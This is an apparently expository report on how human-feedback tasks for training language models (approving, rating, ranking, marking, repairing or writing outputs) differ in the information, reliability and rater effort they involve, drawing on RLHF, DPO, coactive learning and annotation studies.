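# Task design for human feedback: repairing and completing model outputs versus approving or ranking them

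## What raters are asked to do and how their answers train a reward model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing until it can continue a passage plausibly. That alone does not make it answer questions well or decline harmful requests, so developers then train it on feedback from people. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes as the dominant technique for fitting such a model to human goals. People paid to give this feedback are called raters. Some work on long contracts, and others are crowdworkers, whom a company hires task by task through an online platform.

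Raters can accept a model's output, score it, rank it against others, mark its errors, correct it, finish it, or ignore it and write a better one. Rankings became the standard choice, in part because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). It is much less settled whether ranking is also the best use of raters' time.

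### From a ranking to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and first had them write whole answers to prompts. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled several answers from their models for each prompt in a larger set of 33,000, and had the contractors rank the answers.

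They then fitted a reward model to those rankings. This is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, which scores an answer to a given prompt. In the final step, the language model answered unlabelled prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model discouraged it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Raters take no part in this last step, so a limited number of labels can guide a very large amount of training.

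A ranking contains no scores, so the researchers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for prompt $x$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

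The training data are preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, one labelled better than the other. For a pair with scores $r_c$ (chosen) and $r_r$ (rejected), the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

Suppose a rater prefers an answer with the right date to one with a wrong date, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training widens the gap in the rater's favour, with a push proportional to one minus the probability, so the push is stronger when the order is wrong (0.73) than when it is right (0.27). Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,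 so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.2.

Developers have collected comparisons for this formula in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers at once, because one ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, showed only two, so as to cover more varied prompts, and also asked how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 81% of the helpfulness test pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing, of those where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

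Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO scores each output by how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than a frozen earlier copy is, and puts those scores into the same loss.

### Seven tasks on one wrong date

Suppose a user asks for a short paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers:

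> The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for a world's fair. It opened in 1899. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930.

The only error is the tower's opening date, which should be 1889. The table lists the tasks in order of how much text the rater writes, for a rater who knows the date or looks it up.

| Task | What the rater does | The resulting label |
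|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads the answer and rejects it | "Reject" |
| Rating | Gives it a score on a five-point scale | 3 |
| Ranking | Compares it with another answer, which has the right year but omits the world's fair, and puts the other one first | Other answer > this answer |
| Marking | Highlights "1899" and changes nothing | The location of the error |
| Repair | Changes "1899" to "1889" | A corrected answer |
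| Completion | Sees only the first two sentences and writes the rest | Half model text, half human text |
| Demonstration | Sees only the user's request and writes the whole paragraph | A human-written answer |

Translators call the repair task post-editing. The order of the tasks roughly follows a distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) between raters who observe an output, raters who share in producing it, and raters who produce it alone. The tasks are not ordered by effort, since ranking nine long answers can easily take longer than changing one digit.

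The seven tasks do not all test the same skill. In completion and demonstration, the rater never sees the wrong date and has to supply the right one. A rater who believes the tower opened in 1899 will write that. Lambert notes that in ranking, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown. Two answers that both say 1899 therefore still produce a usable preference pair.

Labels other than rankings can train a reward model too. Researchers can fit one to ratings by ordinary regression, and to approvals by having it predict "accept" or "reject". A repair gives them a preference pair if they assume that the rater prefers the corrected version to the original. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this interpretation to a 2020 proposal whose proposers did not test it. Repairs, completions and demonstrations can also serve as texts for the language model to imitate, without a reward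 model. Researchers have yet to explore much of this. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, lists the marking of error spans, a standard way of evaluating translations, among the kinds of feedback that researchers had not yet fully used to improve models.

### What is left for people to label

Programs and language models can now do some of the raters' work more cheaply. A program can check answers in mathematics and compliance with instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g". Elsewhere, another language model can compare outputs. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal sums on human preference pairs, priced at $1.30 each, and on pairs that one model wrote and another labelled, priced at one to two cents each. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On helpfulness, no human dataset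 beat the synthetic one at any budget up to $1,000. Human pairs kept improving the models as the budget grew, and at $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, they never caught up. The human and synthetic pairs also contained different texts from different sources, so the results don't depend only on who did the judging. The study tested only pairwise comparison, so it doesn't show how well the models would have done if the same money had been spent on repairs.

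People still have an advantage when they have information the model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without a message about the fault. When the researchers had planted the errors, a small model fixed 78% with the message and 43% without, and a larger model fixed 96% and 86%. A model wrote those messages, so these results measure the value of outside information regardless of who supplies it. Complaints from real users also helped, raising the small model's success rate from 26% to 53% and the larger model's from 70% to 89%. Compared with planted errors, the gain was smaller for the small model and bigger for the larger one. However, the automatic check of whether a revision had worked matched human annotators much less well on the real complaints.

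Lambert says that developers of the latest models do not disclose how they divide their data between human and AI feedback, and that much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preferences and rubrics, which are checklists of criteria, as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can verify an answer. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for sending scarce expert effort to the difficult items and leaving simple annotation to models. The outputs that still need a person will therefore tend to have errors that are harder to see than a wrong year in a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower.

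### Measuring quality and effort

Label quality covers a label's accuracy, consistency, and usefulness for training. The simplest test of accuracy is to give raters an output with a known fault, such as the 1899 sentence, and count how many catch it. This test works only where there is a right answer, so it can't be used for preferences about tone.

Researchers therefore often fall back on agreement between raters. The measure that recurs in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha:

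$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, 0 means they disagree as much as they would if their labels had been shuffled at random, and 0.5 means they disagree half as much as that. Alpha is a stricter measure than the percentage agreement that many papers report. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each of two options wins half the time, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and 72.6% corresponds to an alpha of about 0.45. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found no agreement statistics in most of the major RLHF papers it covered.

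Self-consistency is a rater's agreement with their own earlier labels. To measure it, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, took 800 translations and showed 200 of them twice, in separate blocks. A rater can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rater who mistakenly believes that 1899 is the correct date will approve it every time.

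Rater effort is the time, actions and mental load that a label requires. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) counted clicks and keystrokes and divided by the length of the text. Correcting translations took 0.6 actions per character, and marking their errors took 0.03. Changing one digit in the Eiffel Tower answer, which has about 180 characters, takes a click, a deletion and a keystroke, or roughly 0.02 actions per character. Typing a new paragraph of the same length would take at least 1 action per character. Mental load is harder to observe, and researchers mostly ask raters how difficult the task felt.

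Developers ultimately care about the trained model's performance, which they usually report as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a reference output. The judge is now often another language model, which is a problem for evaluating repaired outputs. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed a planted error, the judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used chose the larger model's fixed version just 55% of the time. Such an evaluation could easily undervalue training on corrections.

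These measures can conflict. In Kreutzer and colleagues' 2020 experiment, raters agreed less when marking errors than when correcting them, but training on either kind of label improved a translation model. Low agreement is a warning sign, but the labels can still be useful.

### Active learning and the claim under test

The term "active learning" has unrelated meanings in education and machine learning. In education, it means that students do something with the material, such as solving a problem or explaining a step, instead of only listening or reading. In machine learning, it means that an algorithm chooses which items people should label, typically those the model is most uncertain about, to learn more from fewer labels. This report uses "active learning" in the educational sense and calls the machine learning practice "query selection".

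If the educational idea applies to raters, people who must produce text will attend more closely to the output and so label it better. A rater who only has to press "approve" can skim the Eiffel Tower paragraph and miss the wrong date, while one who has to hand back a correct paragraph has more reason to check each sentence. This is plausible, but only if producing text raises attention and the extra attention goes into finding errors that matter, rather than polishing sentences that were already fine (over-editing). Anchoring also works against the benefit, because seeing an output tends to pull the rater's own wording and judgement towards it.

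A clean test would give comparable raters the same outputs at the same pay, vary only the task, and count the planted errors they catch. Comparing trained models is not enough, because a model trained on repairs might beat one trained on approvals even if both groups of raters read equally carefully. A repair such as "1889" gives the model more information than "reject" does.

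## How much each kind of label tells the learner

A reward model can learn from a rejection, a ranking or a corrected date. To compare how informative these labels are, we need a single model of how raters produce them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person is more likely to pick an option with a high reward. Their examples come from robotics, where people nudge a robot arm or switch it off, but the idea isn't specific to robots.

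Let $C$ be the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of the output that option $c$ stands for. The probability that the rater picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks good options. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and when $\beta$ is very large they almost always pick the best one. With two outputs and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. It is the probability distribution that makes no assumptions about a person except that their choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average.

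The learner (here, the reward model in training) gives more weight to reward functions under which the rater's pick was likely, and less to the others. How informative a label is therefore depends on the options the rater passed over as well as the one they picked.

### What the rater could have picked instead

In an approval task, "accept" stands for the output on the screen, but it is less obvious what "reject" stands for. Jeon and colleagues treat it as standing for the output the person expected, because people in experiments rewarded and punished performance relative to their expectations. On this reading, an approval shows that the output exceeded the rater's expectations, which the learner can't observe and which may well rise as the model improves.

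In a ranking task, the options are all the possible orders of the items. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits a ranking of four items into three successive choices. The rater picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The choice formula applies at each step.

Marking errors is similar to a task that Jeon and colleagues outlined but did not test, in which a person picks the best stretch of a robot's path. In error marking, the rater picks the worst parts instead, and can usually highlight as many words as they like. The options are then all the subsets of the words, including the empty one.

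A repair can be treated as a choice between the original and the improved version, which makes it a pairwise comparison in which the rater wrote one of the outputs. It can also be treated as a choice among all the texts the rater might have produced by editing. The second interpretation gives the learner far more information from the same label, but it is riskier. A rater who changes 1899 to 1889 in the Eiffel Tower paragraph has not considered most of those texts, so the learner would be wrong to conclude that they prefer the corrected paragraph to a better-written one that would have taken another ten minutes.

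### Why untouched text is weak evidence

One remedy is to put the rater's effort into the formula. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) does this for people who push a robot arm off its planned path, with a penalty proportional to the square of the change. A version for text, with original $y$ and repaired text $y'$, would be

$$P(y' \mid y) \propto e^{\beta r(y') - \lambda d(y,\, y')}$$

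where $d$ is the size of the edit and $\lambda$ is the cost of each unit of editing. Leaving the text alone costs nothing.

Suppose that one sentence in five contains an error, that $\beta = 1$, and that the rater either leaves a sentence or changes it. Correcting a wrong sentence raises the reward by 3, and changing a right one lowers it by 3. If editing took no effort, raters would leave 95% of the right sentences and 5% of the wrong ones, so only about 1% of the untouched sentences would be wrong. Now suppose the effort of each edit lowers the reward by 3. Raters leave nearly all the right sentences, but the effort cancels the gain from correcting a wrong one, so they also leave half of the wrong sentences. About 11% of the untouched sentences are then wrong. Edits become better evidence of an error, since 98% of the edited sentences were wrong, compared with 83% when editing took no effort.

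The example assumes that raters notice every error, but real raters miss many. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. If raters miss half of the wrong sentences in the example, 16% of the untouched sentences are wrong, compared with 20% before anyone read them. The size of an edit also understates the effort it takes. Changing one digit of 1899 takes a moment, but looking up the date takes longer, and a rater can save that time by leaving the sentence as it is. A developer who counts every unedited sentence as approved will therefore train on many errors.

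When raters can choose between tasks, their choice, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, also gives the learner information. A rater who could have repaired an answer but rejected it instead probably thought it was too flawed to fix.

### Counting bits

One bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities. A label chosen from $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. It carries that much only if every option was equally likely beforehand and the rater makes no mistakes.

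| Task | Number of options | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2 | 1 |
| Rating on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Full ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 |
| Marking any of 20 words | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Replacing one of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Mistakes reduce these figures a lot. The information in a label is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the part of that uncertainty that comes from the rater's own noise. For a pair that could go either way, judged by raters who are right 73% of the time, this is

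$$1 + 0.73 \log_2 0.73 + 0.27 \log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16$$

so it takes more than six such labels to make up one bit.

The 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported was agreement between raters, not accuracy. If two raters make independent mistakes and agree that often, each is right about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bits per label. Casper and colleagues list agreement rates from 63% to 77% across three RLHF projects, and the same conversion gives 0.20 to 0.44 bits. Raters who share a misconception will agree more often than equally accurate raters whose mistakes are independent, so the true figures could be lower.

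Predictable labels also carry less information. If raters accept 90% of a model's outputs, an approval label carries at most 0.47 bits, and if they accept 99%, it carries at most 0.08. Approvals therefore become less informative as the model improves. Marks on individual words are also less informative when errors are rare. If each word has a 5% chance of being wrong, the marks on a 20-word sentence carry at most 5.7 bits. Ranking nine answers produces 36 preference pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must rank above C.

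### Bits about text and bits about reward

Even after these deductions, marking and repair have a much higher ceiling than a pairwise comparison. The ceiling overstates their advantage, though, because it counts everything unpredictable about the label, and a reward model can use only the part that depends on the reward.

Suppose a rater rewrites a clumsy phrase and could have used any of eight equally good wordings. Their choice among the eight carries three bits of information about their writing habits, but none about which wording is better. Similarly, the change from 1899 to 1889 gives a lot of information about the Eiffel Tower but little about what raters value. It shows mainly that they like dates to be correct, which the reward model may have already learned from its first few hundred labels.

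Pairwise comparisons can also carry information that is irrelevant to the reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a worst-case query from which a robot learns nothing about the reward, whatever the person answers. Two paraphrases of equal quality would make such a query, because the person would choose between them at random. The answer would carry one full bit, but none of it would concern the reward. Work in this area therefore measures information gain about the reward, which never exceeds the information in the answer and is often far less. If a developer trains the language model to imitate the repaired text, the date and the wording are also useful information, because the model should learn them too.

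I know of no way to read the reward content of a repair off the number of words changed.

 

### Learning from slightly better outputs

Coactive learning is a theory of feedback in which the user returns an improved output. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed it with web search, film recommendations and machine translation in mind. In round $t$ the learner receives a request $x_t$ and shows an output $y_t$, and the user sends back $\bar{y}_t$, which should be better but need not be the best possible output, $y_t^*$. If $U$ is the value of an output to the user, the feedback is α-informative when

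$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha \left[ U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t) \right] - \xi_t$$

Here $\alpha \in (0, 1]$ is the share of the possible improvement that the user delivers, and the slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ covers the shortfall in rounds where they deliver less. Suppose a paragraph is worth 6 to the user and the best possible one is worth 10. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a repair must raise the value to at least 7. If the user's edit lowers it to 5 instead, the slack for that round is 2.

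The learner describes each output by a list of numerical features $\phi$ and estimates the value of an output as a weighted sum of them. It shows the output with the highest estimate, and after each repair it updates the weights $w$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

The average regret is how far the outputs shown fall short of the best ones, averaged over $T$ rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

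$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w_*$ holds the user's true weights and $R$ is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The proof squeezes the learned weights from two sides. Because the learner always shows its own favourite, each update points away from its current weights or at right angles to them, so the length of $w$ grows no faster than $2R\sqrt{T}$. Meanwhile, each repair increases the overlap between $w$ and $w_*$ by exactly the improvement that the user made. The total improvement therefore can't exceed $2R\sqrt{T}\lVert w_* \rVert$, and the definition of $\alpha$ converts improvement into regret.

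Small repairs are thus enough in principle, though halving the second term takes four times as many repairs. The first term doesn't shrink if raters keep making harmful edits. For example, an average slack of 0.1 with $\alpha = 0.25$ keeps the bound at or above 0.4. In simulations on search-ranking data, feedback with $\alpha = 0.1$ led to more regret than feedback with $\alpha = 1$, but the increase was much smaller than the factor of ten in the formula.

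The guarantee depends on assumptions that language models don't meet. The user's values must be a weighted sum of features, and *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that the learner and the user must both have access to all of those features. The guarantee also assumes that the learner updates after every repair. If it waits for $k$ repairs, the second term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so collecting 10,000 repairs before retraining makes that term 100 times larger. Users must also make outputs better on the whole. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with data from 16 students using Google, whose clicks implied a better ranking than the original for about 60% of queries and a worse one for about 10%. This is weak evidence for paid repair, because clicking on search results is very different from rewriting a paragraph.

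The update rule shows an advantage of repair over ranking. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the rater preferred an answer that had the right year but left out the world's fair. The rule therefore raises the weight on correct dates but also lowers the weight on mentioning the fair, which nobody wanted. A repair that changes only the date changes only the weight on dates. Over-editing removes this advantage, and the same problem arises when people physically correct robots. *Physical Interaction as Communication* notes that a push meant to bring the arm closer to the table can accidentally alter other features of its motion. That work derives the same update rule from its effort model. The effort penalty drops out of the derivation because it doesn't depend on the reward, and an output that the person leaves alone produces no update.

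### Six feedback types in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated control environments: six in which a body learns to run, walk, hop or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with driving. The study used no human raters or language models. Programs generated ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of descriptive feedback, which score or compare clusters of similar situations instead of whole stretches of behaviour. For each type, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 labels, used it to train an agent, and measured the agent's true reward.

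Other label types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive types generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts, but in others, including the swimming task, agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

Corrections and demonstrations produced the reward functions that correlated least with the true reward in the locomotion tasks. But this correlation predicted the agents' performance poorly, and some agents came close to expert performance in the humanoid task even though it was low. In a preliminary test in one environment, corrections were the weakest type of label, and every pair of types that excluded them did better than either type alone. Comparisons remained relatively effective when the researchers reduced the number of labels.

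Metz and colleagues also added noise to the rewards used to generate the labels. The learned reward functions then tracked the true reward less closely, with larger drops for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. But moderate noise sometimes improved the agents' performance, particularly for corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from distinguishing sharply between nearly equal behaviours.

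These results are weak evidence about repairing text. To simulate a correction, an expert agent replayed the whole segment of up to 50 steps from the same starting point, and the researchers kept the result if it scored higher. This is closer to a new demonstration than to changing one digit, and it loses the benefit of changing one thing at a time. The reward model also used each correction only as a preference pair. Every type received about the same number of labels, so the comparison leaves out any extra time a person would need to make a correction rather than a rating.

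### Richness against efficiency

Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback as one of the fundamental problems of RLHF. Comparisons are easy to give but don't show how strongly the rater prefers one output. In their example, people always see that action A is worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and looks worthless in the rest. Most comparisons favour A, even though B is worth 4 on average. Corrections contain more detail but take more effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. Written comments can convey a great deal but are difficult to turn into a reward.

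Unlike Casper and colleagues, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues quantified this trade-off. They studied the simple task of teaching a classifier which words are positive and which are negative, and timed crowdworkers on picking and ranking words. They then used simulated annotators to count how many answers the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. The times per answer below, including the time to label a single word, are estimates modelled from crowdsourced experiments.

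| Task | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and divide positive from negative | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling but took only about 42% less time, and picking one word saved slightly more time than ranking. Information per second peaked at three words for picking, while for ranking it kept rising up to ten words, the largest number considered. Under different assumptions about response times, the best task was picking one of two words.

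Model outputs take much longer to read than single words, which probably strengthens the case for richer labels. If reading takes up most of the rater's time, the useful measure is bits per output read, which is at most 0.5 for a pairwise comparison, 1.1 for a ranking of four and 2.1 for a ranking of nine. A rater who has already read an answer closely enough to reject it can also mark the error with little extra effort. Repair is less certain to be worth the time, because fixing an error can take much longer than finding it.

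People may also give much less information than a rich format allows. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of robots that ask which object a user means, 20 participants took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer an open question and 2.69 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. Of the open answers, 89% had three words or fewer, and all 20 participants preferred the yes-or-no format. Paid raters have more reason to write at length, but giving them an open text box won't by itself make them do so.

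The best task can also change during training. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for a demonstration or a comparison at each step. Demonstrations were more informative early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for refining its estimate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that, under its model of human choice, collecting demonstrations first and then using them to choose comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that selects the format of each query by its expected information, the effort it requires and the probability that the person will answer.

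## How approval, rating and ranking work and where they go wrong

Approval, rating and ranking each require the rater to apply a different standard. Approval needs one cutoff, such as "good enough to send to the user". A five-point rating needs four cutoffs, and two conscientious raters following the same instructions can still disagree about where "good" turns into "very good". Ranking needs no cutoff, but the rater has to find the differences between the outputs and decide which differences matter most.

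### Why comparisons need no shared scale

Suppose that rater $j$'s impression of output $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the output's quality, $b_j$ is the rater's leniency and $e_{ij}$ is random error. A lenient rater's 4 may then mean the same as a strict rater's 3. When one rater compares outputs 1 and 2, only the difference counts:

$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = q_1 - q_2 + e_{1j} - e_{2j}$$

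A rater's leniency cancels out when they compare outputs. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) gives this as an advantage of comparison, and notes that a rater's leniency can also change over time. Developers can remove some of the leniency from ratings as well by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores, but only if each rater has scored enough outputs.

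But the level of quality also cancels, so a preference between two Eiffel Tower paragraphs that both say 1899 doesn't record that both are wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) let raters answer "neither response is valid" when both responses were hopeless. The team's best Bradley–Terry reward model still had no fixed scale. Its scores on a benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a single score meant little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A reward model they trained on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant a perfectly helpful answer. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard needs scores like the second model's.

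### How often ratings and rankings disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and rankings for the same 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Crowdworkers either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or compared a pair and chose the first, the second or "equal". The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item and turned the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. They counted a match only when the ratings and rankings produced the same result.

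| Verdicts from the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings, a winner in the ranking | 27.5% |
| A winner in the ratings, tie in the ranking | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The roughly 60% disagreement therefore comes mostly from pairs that were tied in only one format. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. Rounding may have added to the ties. Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three scores to a whole number when they measured agreement between workers. If they did the same here, averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would have counted as equal.

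Different people also did the two tasks (13 workers on each), so some disagreement would have appeared even with a single format. Within the ranking task, the researchers compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. Changing the format therefore made little more difference than changing the worker, though it probably made some, because pooling three workers' choices for each format should have raised the agreement between formats.

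*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had the same people rate items and choose between them, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The 33 annotators came from a graduate computer science course and covered 720 pairs. The preference implied by an annotator's ratings matched their own direct choice 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either winner. The other 12% were outright reversals, close to the 14% that Bansal and colleagues found across separate groups.

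But people also contradict themselves within one format. In the 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, raters who judged the same items twice agreed with themselves with an average alpha of only 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for pairwise judgements, a gap small enough to be chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't repeat either task, so we can't tell how many of their reversals came from the change of format. They also found that the items annotators strongly disagreed on in one format were mostly different from those in the other, and concluded that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. I put less weight on this because, with only two annotators per item, the small overlap could be chance.

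The Nvidia raters scored both answers and then immediately chose between them, with no option to call them equally good. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This procedure encourages consistency, because a rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 would look careless choosing the lower-scored one. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, there was still a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale seems too coarse to capture such differences, which may also help explain the most common mismatch in the table above.

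Some evidence suggests that people apply different standards when rating than when ranking. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, workers who ranked preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while those who rated marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. Elsewhere the researchers describe the reverse, with workers giving dense answers higher ratings and paying more attention to accuracy when comparing. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six crowdsourcing experiments and found stronger evidence of a difference between formats in the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines. That evidence consists of p-values, which also depend on the number of answers, and the experiments ranged from 388 to 1,000 answers.

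### Which labels are more reliable and useful

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the common view that comparing is easier than scoring. Sixteen students rated translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared pairs of translations.

| Measure | Ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's leniency and spread | 0.28 | Not applicable |
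| Agreement among the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| How easy the task felt (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Improvement in the translation model (BLEU points) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The model started with a BLEU score of 27.0, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. Raters found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other when scoring, and hard to choose between two similar or similarly bad translations when comparing. The reward model trained on ratings predicted translation quality better than the one trained on comparisons. This is decent evidence that ratings aren't inherently worse, but it isn't a clean test of the formats, because the researchers had 800 rated translations but only 400 distinct pairs, and different people did the rating and the comparing. Careful raters may matter more than the format. An earlier attempt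 to improve translations of product titles with 148,000 star ratings from ordinary users had disappointing results, and its researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

Dsouza and Kovatchev likewise found similar agreement in the two formats. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences that recorded strength.

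The Nvidia data allow the closest comparison of trained reward models because both kinds of label cover the same prompts and answers. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. The preference model's training data included how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer, and without that information it scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and preferences second gave 93.7, so the two formats seem to carry partly different information. These gaps are small, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later dropped RewardBench because top models were scoring close to the maximum and some correct answers could be identified by their formatting.

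The format of the final evaluation can also affect which training format looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by ranking, the ranking-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the ranking-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0. That 0.7-point gap is too small to show that evaluation by rating favours rating-trained models, but the ranking-trained model's advantage clearly disappeared.

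### What raters do when they don't read closely

Yes-bias is a tendency to agree regardless of content, and satisficing is settling for the first answer that seems adequate instead of looking for the best one. In an approval task, both lead raters to approve. If 90% of outputs are fine, a rater who accepts everything unread is right 90% of the time but catches none of the faults, so the developer can't detect the problem from overall accuracy. A pairwise comparison has no "yes" option, so a rater who skims has to choose by position or by the first difference they notice. If the developer randomises the order, choosing by position only adds noise.

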